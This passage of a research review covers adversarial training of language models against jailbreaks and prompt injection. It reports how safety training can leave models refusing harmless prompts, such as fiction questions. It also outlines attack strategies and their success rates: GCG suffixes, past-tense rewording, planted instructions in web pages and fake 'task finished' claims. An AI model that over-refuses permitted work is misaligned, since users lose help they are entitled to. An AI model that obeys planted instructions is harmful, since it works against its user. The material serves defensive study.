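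Ordinary training data can also weaken a model's resistance to attacks. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filtered the Tülu training mix to remove examples that damage safety. Training on the filtered mix made two kinds of attack less successful on all four models tested, with comparable general ability. Removing examples at random did not have the same effect, and on one small model one of these attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time after random removal, compared with 47.7% for the full mix. A developer who adds attacks to the mix without checking the rest of it may therefore lose some of the resistance those attacks were meant to build.

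### Three ways to train on the result

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. For an attack x and a target reply y*, it minimises −log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model gives that reply. It works even if the model currently fails every time. But it trains the model only on the target reply and gives no feedback on the replies the model would have written itself.

Preference training uses a better reply, y_c, and a worse one, y_r. *Tulu 3* and many other recipes use direct preference optimization, which minimises

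−log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from that copy, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the worse reply less likely.

An old corpus can supply the old model's bad reply as y_r. But at the start of training the new model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero. The loss is therefore log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair, even if the new model would never write anything like the old reply. Some of the training then goes into making an already improbable text even less probable.

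Training on pairs of the new model's own replies avoids this waste. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) train models to resist attacks spread over several turns. In the first round, the model was so unsafe that they rewrote its harmful replies using a prompt that asked for safe ones. In later rounds, they could sample several replies from the model and choose the best and worst. They judged each reply by how the conversation ended, because a reply that looks innocent in the second turn may set up a harmful one in the fifth. They mixed 600 attack goals with 1,000 harmless prompts in each round, and report better safety after three rounds without more over-refusal.

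Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's replies but no pre-written ones, which makes it attractive for an old corpus with no usable replies. However, it has its own problem when the attacks are too weak.

### When an old attack teaches nothing

Many current methods have the model write a group of replies to each prompt and compare each reply's score, r, with the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

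Training makes replies with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the new model answers the bedtime-story attack eight times. Each reply scores 1 if it keeps the film's ending secret and 0 if it reveals it. If one reply reveals the ending, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The bad reply gets an A of −2.65 and each of the seven good ones gets +0.38, so the model learns a good deal from the one bad reply. If all eight replies keep the secret, or all eight reveal it, every score equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing.

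An attack is therefore useful only when its group is mixed. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each reply, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate per reply | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

Suppose 1,000 old attacks each work on the successor 0.5% of the time. If the developer generates eight replies to each attack, or 8,000 in total, only about 39 of the attacks will produce both successes and failures, and the rest will provide no training signal. A 0.5% success rate still matters if an attacker can try a thousand times. Generating 64 replies per attack would raise the chance of a mixed group to 27%, but would take eight times as many replies. Old attacks are especially likely to have such low success rates, because each improvement in the model pushes the rates closer to zero.

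The Qwen developers discarded such groups in advance to avoid wasting training on them. They replayed the plain and jailbreak versions of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, which number 132,778 in the full corpus. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 13,700 prompts remained for the mode where the model reasons before answering, and 6,700 for the mode where it answers directly. If the developers replayed the full set, those are about 10% and 5% of it.

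These shares are surprisingly low, given that about 35% of the model's direct-mode replies to the WildJailbreak test prompts were unsafe. If every prompt had that failure rate, 97% of groups would have been mixed. The model must instead have been almost always safe on some prompts and almost always unsafe on others. An average success rate can therefore badly overstate how much of a corpus is useful for reinforcement learning. The prompts on which the model always failed were discarded, although they were probably the most important ones to fix and supervised fine-tuning could have used them.

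Developers need to choose the scoring rule as carefully as the attacks. When the Qwen developers rewarded only safety, one automated judge rated 100% of the direct-mode replies safe, but the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. They then tried a rule under which an unsafe reply scored at most −10, a refusal scored at most −5, and any other reply was scored for helpfulness. This rule favors a refusal over a harmful answer, but usually favors a safe and helpful answer over both.

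With the new rule, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and the same judge rated 98.1% of replies safe. A second judge rated 86.5% safe, up from 47.5% before training. General ability also fell slightly. In reasoning mode, the score on a set of difficult science questions dropped from 55.9 to 51.2.

### Why prompt injection needs a different target

Refusal is usually an acceptable reply to a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker, but usually not to an indirect prompt injection. If an assistant finds the "marmalade" line on the pancake page and refuses to continue, the attack fails but the user doesn't get a summary. Refusing would also give anyone who can edit a web page an easy way to stop assistants from reading it.

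The correct behaviour is to ignore the planted text, use the rest of the page and finish the task. Developers can often get a suitable training target without writing one. He et al. first run the agent on a clean version of the task and record its actions. They then add the injection and train the agent to take the same actions. For the pancake page, the target is the summary the assistant would have written without the planted line. For preference training, developers can pair a reply that serves the user with one that obeys the injection.

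In reinforcement learning, they use the reward

r = U × (1 − I)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and I is 1 if it carries out the injected one. The agent scores 1 only if it does the first and not the second. Refusing earns 0, the same as obeying the attacker.

He and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same collections of attacks. The following results are for one collection and an agent built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The attack rate is the highest among three kinds of attack that were not in the training data, across 40 test cases.

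| Training | Highest attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 29.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning left the agent slightly harder to attack, with four fewer successful attacks in the 40 cases, but much less useful. Some of the apparent resistance may come from this loss of ability, since an agent that struggles with its user's tasks may also struggle with an attacker's. A Qwen agent showed the same pattern in a milder form.

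Reinforcement learning also reduced usefulness. He and colleagues suspect this is because the reward is a single number for the whole task, so an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early scores the same as one that obeys it. Their own method also scores individual words, by checking whether each was more likely when the agent had been told to ignore the injection or to follow it. Of the four agents they trained this way, the two smaller ones completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, and the two larger ones completed slightly fewer.

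### Keeping some attacks aside

The last step is to test the new model on attacks that were not in its training data. The test also needs harmless prompts. *Olmo 3* averages the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that a model resists with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so a model that refuses everything scores only 50%.

Making sure that the test attacks are new is harder. *Tulu 3* looked for runs of eight words shared by test and training prompts, and counted a test prompt as copied if such runs covered more than half of it. As a result, it removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak from its training data. This method catches copies and small edits but misses paraphrases. *Tulu 3* also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject.

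Two corpora with different names can also share a source. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful prompts, trained its detector on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak. Both corpora draw on the same log of chatbot conversations. To check whether this had inflated the results, the researchers selected 412 test prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used strategies absent from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these prompts.

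The developer has to choose the test attacks before rewriting any of them. Otherwise, one version of the bedtime-story attack may end up in training and another in the test. It is safer to divide the corpus by strategy and source, then keep every rewording and harmless look-alike in the same set as the attack it came from.

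## Does training on known attacks protect against unseen ones?

Training on known attacks usually gives a model some protection against attacks that were not in its training data. The amount of protection depends on how the new attacks differ from the old ones. Researchers use "unseen" for several quite different cases.

### What "unseen" can mean

The table runs roughly from the weakest meaning to the strongest.

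| What is new | In the film example | What could show protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A retired usherette tells the bedtime story, not a projectionist | Attacks set aside at random from the training corpus |
| Goal | The same kind of story gives away the winner of a quiz show | Requests kept out of training, in disguises that training included |
| Setting | The user asks for the story at the end of a long chat about cinemas | Conversations, documents or tools kept out of training |
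| Strategy | A fake film quiz replaces the story | Whole families of attack kept out of training |
| Date | The user tries a trick that nobody had described when the training data closed | Attacks published after that date |
| Attacker | The user reads each refusal and changes the request | A search run against the finished model |

Each test is evidence about its own row and little else. For example, good results on WildJailbreak's own test set show protection against new wording and perhaps new goals, but are weak evidence of protection against new strategies. Public benchmarks have a similar limit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Its organisers select them in tiers to discourage developers from optimising for a known set, but a developer could still have trained on any of them.

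The last two rows don't strictly continue the series, because an attack published next year may use an old strategy, and an adaptive attacker may need only a small rewording. The PIPETTE study (He et al.) notes that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning papers often use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers mean one who keeps revising the attack in response to the model.

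Even a good adaptive attack can miss a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, explain why with a simple inequality. Let R_c(f) be the rate at which model f withstands the best attacker who is restricted to one class of attack, c. If a test covers only the classes in S, out of all classes C, then

min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f)

The test can therefore overstate how well the model withstands its worst class of attack, but never understate it. The two authors cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one technique, which fakes the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker evidently did not explore that technique fully.

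### Strong against one attack, weaker against others

In 2024, *HarmBench* reported an early test of whether such training protects against new strategies. Its researchers trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, against a single automated attack called GCG. GCG appends a string of characters to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to raise the probability that the model will begin its reply with a compliant opening. It chooses the changes using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing the string would affect that probability.

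Running GCG from scratch took about 20 minutes per attack, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved eight of them at each of 500 training steps. The model trained on the improved attacks with two losses:

L_away = −log(1 − f(t|x))

L_toward = −log f(refusal|x)

The first loss falls as the compliant opening becomes less likely, and the second falls as a refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, helped the model stay useful. Every 50 steps, the researchers reset a fifth of the attack pool to keep it varied.

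This method, called R2D2, has an advantage over training on a stored corpus because the attacks keep changing with the model. If the protection does not extend to other attacks, outdated training data is not the reason.

GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. The trained model also resisted every other attack tested better than a similar model without the training. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language after seeing how the target replied. The researchers concluded that developers might need to train on several different kinds of attack.

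### The past tense

A few months later, a much simpler attack got past R2D2 and most of the leading models of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version produced an unsafe reply.

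| Model | Direct request | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single attempt already worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The results above used GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 as the judge, the attack's success rate against R2D2 rose from 21% to 56%.

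By the Llama judge's count, GCG strings made for an unrelated open model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. The newer model was therefore far better at resisting GCG, which was already public, but somewhat worse at resisting the new past-tense attack. One would expect this if developers patch the attacks they know about, although it doesn't show what OpenAI trained on.

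Training on past-tense examples fixed the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests with refusals, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of these pairs and ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50 requests. The last column shows how often the model refused borderline but harmless requests.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
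|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Once the model had been trained on the strategy, the protection extended easily to new goals. Much of the over-refusal might have been avoidable, because the researchers added general conversations rather than harmless questions about the past, which could have served the same purpose as WildJailbreak's look-alikes.

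Changing the tense of a request defeated models that could refuse the same request when asked directly, even though a person would see the change as new wording, the weakest kind of novelty in the first table. How new an attack seems to people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will resist it.

### Retesting Gemini with adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind tested a successor model, Gemini 2.5, first by replaying old attacks and then by searching for new ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tried to train agents to ignore planted instructions to send a user's private information to an attacker. They generated thousands of successful injections with automated attacks and placed them in varied conversations. To get good replies for training, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the replies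 that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples with supervised fine-tuning and did further adversarial training with reinforcement learning.

The researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools they had kept out of the adversarial training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that adversarial training protects against old attacks in new settings, but it doesn't show whether the training protects against new attacks.

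The results were less encouraging in adaptive tests, where attacks searched for new injections that would make Gemini 2.5 leak a passport number through an email or calendar function. Only the email function had been in the training data. The Beam Search attack appends random-looking text, while the TAP and Actor Critic attacks use ordinary language.

| Function | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
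|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is about 47 percentage points, but it varies widely between attacks. Protection against random-looking text extended fully to the calendar function, while protection against TAP barely did. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

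The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The researchers think this may have made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training would have made the result easier to interpret. Adding a warning to the prompt of the older model, which had no adversarial training, reduced TAP's success with the calendar function to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% on the adversarially trained model without a warning.

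Anthropic more recently had a similar problem. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely than before to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. The training therefore weakened protection in the new setting.

### Do new attacks reuse old strategies?

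Optimists expect, with good reason, that training on known attacks will help against unseen ones. They think new attacks mostly recombine old strategies, so a developer who covers those strategies has covered most future attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) examines whether later jailbreaks recombine skills present in earlier ones, and trains models on those skills. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind PIPETTE, cites jailbreak research as showing that later attacks often reuse and recombine earlier strategies. Damianakis and Psounis also cite evidence that covering more skills improves resistance to unseen jailbreaks even when the amount of training data stays the same.

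Prompt injections show a similar pattern. In the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use, the median template in curated collections combines three techniques from two classes. But even a short list of techniques allows many attacks, since 34 techniques can form 5,984 different sets of three. The optimists must therefore also claim that a model trained on individual techniques can resist combinations it has never seen.

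Sceptics of this second claim argue that the model learns the marks of known attacks, such as odd strings of characters or urgent commands, and that the next strategy will lack them. He et al. make this argument about prompt injection. They say existing defences in effect check whether a piece of text resembles known injections, when what matters is whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. An attacker can pursue the same goal with text that doesn't resemble known injections. In one of their examples, an injection written as a first-person account of past events instead of commands gets past a model trained to resist such attacks.

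Both sides could be partly right, because attacks may share strategies even if models learn only the marks of the attacks they were trained on. If the optimists are right about what models learn, training on some families of attack should protect against others that share their strategies, and the protection should grow as training covers more strategies. If the sceptics are right, a family should stop working only once it enters the training data. Models should also refuse harmless prompts that have the same marks, and attackers should be able to succeed by removing the marks from the same request.

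The past-tense results fit the sceptics' predictions well. A proper test of the recombination claim requires a list of strategies drawn up before the new attacks appear. Without one, an optimist could classify a question about the past as harmless framing, an old strategy in a new form. Categories that broad would cover any attack, so the claim could never be proved wrong.

### Leaving out whole families of attack

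The sceptics' clearest support comes from *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), which trained a defence called AlphaSteer on a growing number of jailbreak families and tested it on a Mistral model. AlphaSteer steers the model's internal activity as it runs instead of retraining its weights, so the results may not apply fully to ordinary adversarial training.

| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
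|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Adding AutoDAN attacks to the training data reduced AutoDAN's score from 35.8 to 1.9, but PAIR's only from 38.5 to 37.5. Training on three families of attacks gave little protection against the other three.

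Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, found much broader protection. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it any jailbreak templates. (It may still have read some during pretraining.) They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites and tested it on five other attack methods, scoring each reply as

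SR = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the reply is, from 1 to 5. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%.

To test whether the source of the attacks mattered, the researchers repeated the training with PAIR attacks instead of their attacker's rewrites. The second model improved sharply on PAIR but much less on the other methods, and its average score fell by only 28.6%. The gap between the two models on unseen attacks is probably larger than these averages suggest, because only the second model had trained on PAIR.

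So training on one set of attacks can protect against methods that work quite differently, as the optimists predict. But the side effects suggest that the first model did this largely by learning to recognize a surface feature of the attacks. It refused none of 100 everyday requests, yet it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts on XSTest, the over-refusal test, and only 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that the model classifies prompts by their framing and not by the user's intent. Many jailbreaks use fictional framing, so refusing most fictional prompts stops many attacks, but it also makes the model much less useful to novelists.

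Even then, a set of hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. In one test, attacks translated into less common languages became slightly more successful after training, although their score remained low. The model's score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. All these results come from a single eight-billion-parameter model.

Training on a wider range of attacks can also improve the filters that some developers place around a model, but it doesn't stop every unseen attack. In *DARWIN* (2026), attack families left out of a filter's training succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker used in training had 50 strategies, and 26% of the time when it had 200.

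### Training on the rule instead of the marks

If models learn only the marks of known attacks because training doesn't require more, a different training task might help. He et al. tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen agent. They first trained it on fixed injections plus new ones from RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The new injections relied mostly on two templates.

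This narrow training lowered the average success rate of unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive search succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%. But the training raised the success rate of one unseen family of injections from 25.7% to 30.7%, which the researchers present as a failure to generalise. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

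He and colleagues then trained the agent to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's task. In the pancake example, the agent would check whether someone who wanted a recipe summary would need it to end with "marmalade", however the planted line is worded. After this added training, the average success rate fell to 4.2% for unseen static attacks and to 27.5% for the adaptive search. The agent also regained some usefulness, completing 54.6% of ordinary tasks.

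The full method, RETA, adds reinforcement learning and an attacker rewarded for finding strategies not covered by its earlier attacks. On two small models, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is some of the better evidence that training on known attacks protects against unseen ones, because the tests included strategies absent from training and attackers who could revise their attempts. But the tests used only 40 cases per model, so a single successful attack changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

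The paper also reports that, across several existing defences on the Qwen model, the highest success rate averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the researchers measured the static rate on 420 cases and the adaptive rate on the 40 chosen for being vulnerable, so some of the increase probably comes from the choice of cases and not from the attackers' ability to adapt.

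*AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggests that defences may not need jailbreaks in their training data. Its defence learns which of a model's attention heads (components that move information between words) to strengthen or weaken. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training data also included two kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

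One possible explanation is that the model could already detect the harmful request under the disguise and only needed to learn to refuse it. That would be encouraging, because the model would not need to learn each new disguise. But ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests alone did far worse in the WildJailbreak experiments. The experiments used different models, attacks and training methods, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

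### Sorting attacks by date

The most direct test of whether old attacks protect against future ones would be to train a model on all attacks published before a certain date and test it on all those published afterwards. This is difficult, partly because people copy and edit each other's jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) arranges jailbreaks by date, but to test detectors, not to train chat models. Its researchers compared the first 150 characters of prompts in one collection with 76 prompts from another, and removed 18 whose dates were inconsistent. This check would have missed an old jailbreak with a new opening.

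A second problem is that later attacks may differ from earlier ones in more than their date. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a defence for models that read images as well as text. Its researchers fixed the defence's prompts after building seven attacks, then added four more about six weeks later. All four used images, whereas five of the original seven used text. After comparing the later attacks only with earlier ones that also used images, the researchers attributed the difference in results to the format, not the date. Although the four attacks were new to the defence, they came from existing research.

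*HarmBench* appeared in February 2024 and the past-tense attack in July, so the attack happens to test R2D2 against a strategy published later. R2D2 failed badly, but this is only one attack, and it wasn't chosen at random. Researchers are much more likely to publish attacks that work, so a test made up of newly published attacks would leave out many that failed and could make a model look weaker against new strategies than it is.

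A better test would start with a list of attack strategies, fixed when the training data was finalized. Researchers would collect later attempts, including failed ones, and separate those that recombine listed strategies from those that use a new one. If the model resisted the first group well but the second poorly, that would support the optimists' view of how models learn, and the main question would become how often new strategies appear. If even recombined attacks often succeeded, covering every known strategy would not be enough.

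## Does a larger corpus give more protection?

A larger corpus does not reliably give more protection. In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues trained copies of the same model on two collections of successful prompt injections. In three of four such comparisons, the copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers suggest that a corpus can grow by thousands of attacks without gaining new strategies.

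### The larger corpus that did worse

The two collections came from the automated attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both are language models that learn to write injections by reinforcement learning, and they are rewarded whenever an injection makes the target agent carry out the attacker's task. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, working on 560 simulated tasks in shopping, code management and daily life. The researchers trained each attacker for 250 steps and saved every injection that worked along the way.

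As an attacker, PISmith was clearly better than RL-Hammer. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts per step.

The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each corpus with reinforcement learning. They tested both copies on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, using three attacks that were not in the training data. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting of a chat. TAP and Genetic are adaptive searches that could try about 250 injections per task. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's corpus in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

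They repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the number of hijacked tasks out of 40, again under whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's corpus | PISmith's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

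Only the first row has a large difference. In the others, the difference is only one or two tasks, and the two Llama corpora were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections), so they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

Even the gap of eight tasks could be luck. If the results were independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. They aren't independent, because the tasks overlap a good deal. The 40 tasks have only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks have the same one. The researchers also chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages would probably be lower across all of AgentDojo.

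Lost ability may also explain part of the gap. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen copy trained on RL-Hammer's corpus completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the PISmith copy. Carrying out an injection also takes some skill, which may be partly why the RL-Hammer copy was harder to hijack. The Llama agents did not show this pattern.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more attacks make a model worse. It is better evidence that the number of working attacks poorly predicts how useful they are for training, since PISmith's Qwen corpus was two-thirds larger and came from twice as many tasks, but the models trained on it did not clearly benefit.

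### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker model settles on a few strategies and repeats them in new wording. An attacker rewarded only for success gets the same reward for the hundredth use of a strategy as for the first. Suppose agents often obey an injection stating that the user's task is already finished. Once the attacker produces such injections, training makes them more likely and other strategies rarer. The attacker can then succeed on more tasks by using the same claim, so its success rate rises while its range of strategies narrows.

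Both attackers have features meant to prevent repetition, but these affect the text rather than the strategy. RL-Hammer's developers tried extra rewards for injections that had few phrases in common or whose embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) were far apart. The attacker could earn these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or putting irrelevant text at the start. PISmith's training encourages less predictable word choices, but this encouragement shrinks once the average success rate passes a threshold, so the attacker has less pressure to explore after it has found attacks that work.

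Two lines planted on the pancake page from earlier might both claim that the summary is already finished, one in computer jargon and the other in chatty prose. They share almost no words, so a reward for varied wording counts them as different attacks. A fake formatting note and a fake message from the user may look more alike, because both mention the summary and the word "marmalade", but they use different strategies.

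Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sums up the explanation as "more copies, not more coverage". If repetition caused the poor result, it was probably repetition of the same strategies across many tasks, rather than simply more attacks on each task. PISmith's corpus has about 19 working injections for each Qwen task it broke, fewer than RL-Hammer's 23.

### Two corpora of 1,000 attacks

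An invented example shows how much coverage could matter. Two developers each collect 1,000 injections that worked on the pancake page:

| Strategy | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Fake formatting note | 960 | 200 |
| Claim that the summary is finished | 40 | 200 |
| Fake message from the user | 0 | 200 |
| Urgent appeal | 0 | 200 |
| Text in another language | 0 | 200 |

Suppose every strategy works 50% of the time before training. Training on at least 30 examples of a strategy reduces its success rate to 5% and doesn't affect the others. If later attackers use all five strategies equally often, they succeed 32% of the time against the model trained on corpus A and 5% of the time against the model trained on corpus B. An adaptive attacker who finds the best remaining strategy succeeds 50% of the time against the corpus A model. Adding another 9,000 fake formatting notes to corpus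 A would not change these figures.

Size matters more if the model learns slowly. If it needs 500 examples to learn to resist a strategy, only corpus A gives any protection, and only against fake formatting notes. More data did help in the WildJailbreak experiments, but those examples combined randomly chosen tricks, so a larger sample also brought more variety. If a developer has a fixed training budget, covering more strategies leaves fewer examples of each. Real strategies also overlap, so training on one may give some protection against another.

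### How PIPETTE rewards new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for successful injections whose strategies are missing from a running list. A small language model first writes a record for each strategy in a successful injection, with the strategy's name, the words that implement it, and an explanation that leaves out details such as account numbers.

An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. A technique called sparse dictionary learning then looks for a small set of vectors that can be combined to rebuild all the explanations, by solving

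min over D, Γ of ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the explanation vectors, D contains the 32 dictionary entries, and Γ contains the weights used to combine them. The first term measures how poorly the combinations reproduce the explanations. The second grows with the size of the weights, so each explanation tends to use only a few entries, which is what "sparse" means. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Rewordings of one strategy use the same entries, and an injection that combines strategies can use several.

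A language model reads the records that contribute most to each entry, then names the entry. In one dictionary, one entry describes injections where the attacker pretends the current task is finished, and another describes injections where the attacker presents their goal as an item on a to-do list.

To score a new injection, the system finds the five entries that contribute most to rebuilding its explanation. A larger language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for the injection's strategy. Rescaling the rating to run from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score, ES, and the extra reward is

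r = S × (1 − ES)

where S is 1 if the injection succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful injection rated 5 has an ES of 1 and earns nothing extra. One rated 2 has an ES of 0.25 and earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing however original it is, which discourages the attacker from writing gibberish.

Every 25 steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary from its old records and any new ones that scored below 0.5. Once a strategy is in the dictionary, repeating it earns little extra reward. The system keeps the old records so that the attacker cannot return to an earlier strategy and earn the novelty reward again.

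He and colleagues used the same score to look for mode collapse. They built dictionaries from each attacker's growing corpus and checked how well these accounted for ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stalled or fell after the first 50 steps, and PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60.

This fits the explanation, but the score is an imperfect measure of coverage. PISmith's corpus only grew, so it could not have lost a strategy. The researchers suggest that its score may have fallen because frequent repetitions crowded rarer strategies out of the dictionary. They had also not compared the language model's ratings with human judgements. PIPETTE's attacker trained on a reward based on the same kind of score, so an unrelated measure would be more convincing.

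### PIPETTE's results

The first test changed only the corpus. With ordinary reinforcement learning, training on PIPETTE's attacks reduced the number of hijacked tasks to 8 out of 40 for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Llama. With supervised fine-tuning, the numbers were 1 and 2. All four results were better than those from either of the other corpora.

However, PIPETTE's corpora were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama. Its attacker also practised on twelve tasks per step, while the others practised on four. From the smallest corpus to the largest, the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning had 11, 19 and 8 hijacked tasks. Size alone doesn't explain that pattern, but the comparison doesn't prove that coverage is the cause. A better test would have kept the corpora the same size, as the jailbreak experiments in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* did.

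The complete PIPETTE method adds a task check like RETA's and the word-by-word scoring described earlier. In the table, the static figures are averages over five attacks with 420 cases each. The adaptive figures are for Genetic, the stronger of the two searches, on the 40 selected tasks. The word "to" separates the figures before and after training.

| Model | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
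|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% to 0.5% | – | 61.9% to 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% to 0.4% | 17.5% to 2.5% | 40.2% to 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% to 0.5% | 70.0% to 5.0% | 93.8% to 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% to 2.2% | 92.5% to 10.0% | 50.5% to 49.5% |

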